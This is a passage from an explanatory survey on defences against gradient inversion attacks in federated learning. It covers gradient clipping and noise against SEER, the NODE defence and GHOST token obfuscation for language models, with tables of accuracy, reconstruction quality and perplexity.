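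Garov and colleagues tested clipping and noise against SEER on batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images. They used a clipping limit of 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 3σ.

| σ | Batches with a good reconstruction | Average PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 24.7 |
| 0.001 | 92.4% | 24.4 |
| 0.003 | 90.3% | 22.6 |
| 0.005 | 84.0% | 20.4 |
| 0.007 | 43.5% | 18.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 15.3 |

The pictures get worse gradually, but the success rate drops suddenly because the average PSNR crosses the 19-decibel mark that defines success. Clipping without noise also helped if the limit was low enough. A limit of 1 reduced the success rate from 93.5% to 36.2%. Garov and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs too much noise to be practical, but these tests measured only reconstruction, not how well a model trains with the noise.

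Fowl and colleagues found that imprint modules still visibly leaked private images with a noise level of 0.01. To recover an image, the server divides by a bias gradient, which may be so small that noise changes it substantially. But the server divides every pixel by the same number, so an error in that number changes the picture's brightness and leaves its content visible.

### What noise costs in accuracy

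*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* measured leakage and accuracy under five honest-but-curious attacks. Three clients trained a ResNet-18 on batches of 16 images, with one local step per round. The network used sigmoid activations, which make reconstruction easier. The table gives the final accuracy and the SSIM of images recovered by CI-Net, a generator-based attack that was the strongest of the five against undefended clients. The last two rows show results for NODE, a defence that the same paper proposes.

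| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 SSIM | Chest X-ray accuracy | Chest X-ray SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.99 | 91.2% | 0.95 |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.94 | 85.2% | 0.80 |
| Noise, σ = 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.29 | 85.0% | 0.18 |
| NODE, α = 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.24 | 89.8% | 0.29 |
| NODE, α = 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.08 | 89.3% | 0.06 |

Weak noise lowered accuracy by four to six percentage points and hardly hindered CI-Net. Stronger noise made the images much harder to recover and lowered accuracy by about six points in total. These noise levels are not directly comparable with those in the SEER tests because the networks and training conditions differ.

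Fixed noise does the most harm late in training. Gradients shrink as the model improves, so the same noise eventually drowns them out and the model stops improving. For a bowl-shaped loss, the paper bounds the expected gap between the final loss and the best possible one by

η l a²σ² / (2c),

where η is the step size, a the clipping limit, and l and c describe the curvature of the loss. Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the bound.

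NODE scales the noise to the gradient and adds it only at right angles, so the cosine similarity between the true and altered gradients always equals α. At α = 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient, yet the update still points slightly in the right direction. The averages in the table are clearly better than those for ordinary noise, except that CI-Net recovered somewhat more from the X-rays at α = 0.2 than under the stronger ordinary noise.

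However, the privacy proof for NODE is weaker than the one for ordinary clipping, which enforces its limit for any model. NODE's proof assumes that no example's gradient is larger than a fixed multiple of the average gradient, and a malicious server could choose weights that violate this assumption.

### Replacing the words before training

With text, a client can also defend itself by changing the words before the model processes them. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on GRAB, presented this defence, GHOST, in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*. The client replaces every token with one that has a similar embedding but a different meaning, so an attack that inverts the gradient perfectly recovers the substitutes rather than the original tokens.

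GHOST lists the 70 nearest neighbours of each token. It removes those probably related in meaning, such as other forms of the same word, and widens the search if none remain. It then tries the remaining candidates in each sentence and keeps those that change the model's internal outputs least. In one example, "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" became "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions".

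The table shows the effect on DAGER and the drop in performance for models trained to generate Enron emails. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | ROUGE-1 without defence | ROUGE-1 with GHOST | Perplexity without defence | Perplexity with GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 | 4 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 96 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90 | 8 | 6.5 | 10.9 |

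Perplexity rose by about two-thirds in all three models. The drop in classifier accuracy varied widely. On film review phrases, accuracy fell from 94% to 92% for the largest DeBERTa model but from 94% to 69% for the medium-sized one. For the smaller uncased BERT model, it fell from 92% to 82% with GHOST and to 56% with gradient noise.

Feng and colleagues also found that pruning the gradient by randomly deleting up to 99% of its entries did not hinder DAGER at all. This is hard to reconcile with how DAGER works, since random deletions should push the correct tokens out of the gradient's span. The comparison with pruning is therefore weak evidence for GHOST.

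Feng and colleagues also tested a stronger attacker who knows how GHOST works and tries to reverse the substitutions, using the altered text and all the settings. The best of five methods reached a ROUGE-1 of 29, so most words stayed hidden. But the substitutes can reveal part of the meaning even when no word matches. In the example above, "ends" became "concluded" and "six" became "THREE", so a reader could still guess that something ended and that a number was involved. Unlike differential privacy, GHOST does not limit how much a cleverer attacker might infer.

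Feng and colleagues tested GHOST only against honest-but-curious attackers, with one sentence at a time. Its word substitution should still help against a malicious server, because the original words never enter the training step. But GHOST uses the language model to choose the substitutes, so a client would need to choose them with a trusted copy of the model, not with weights the server has just sent.
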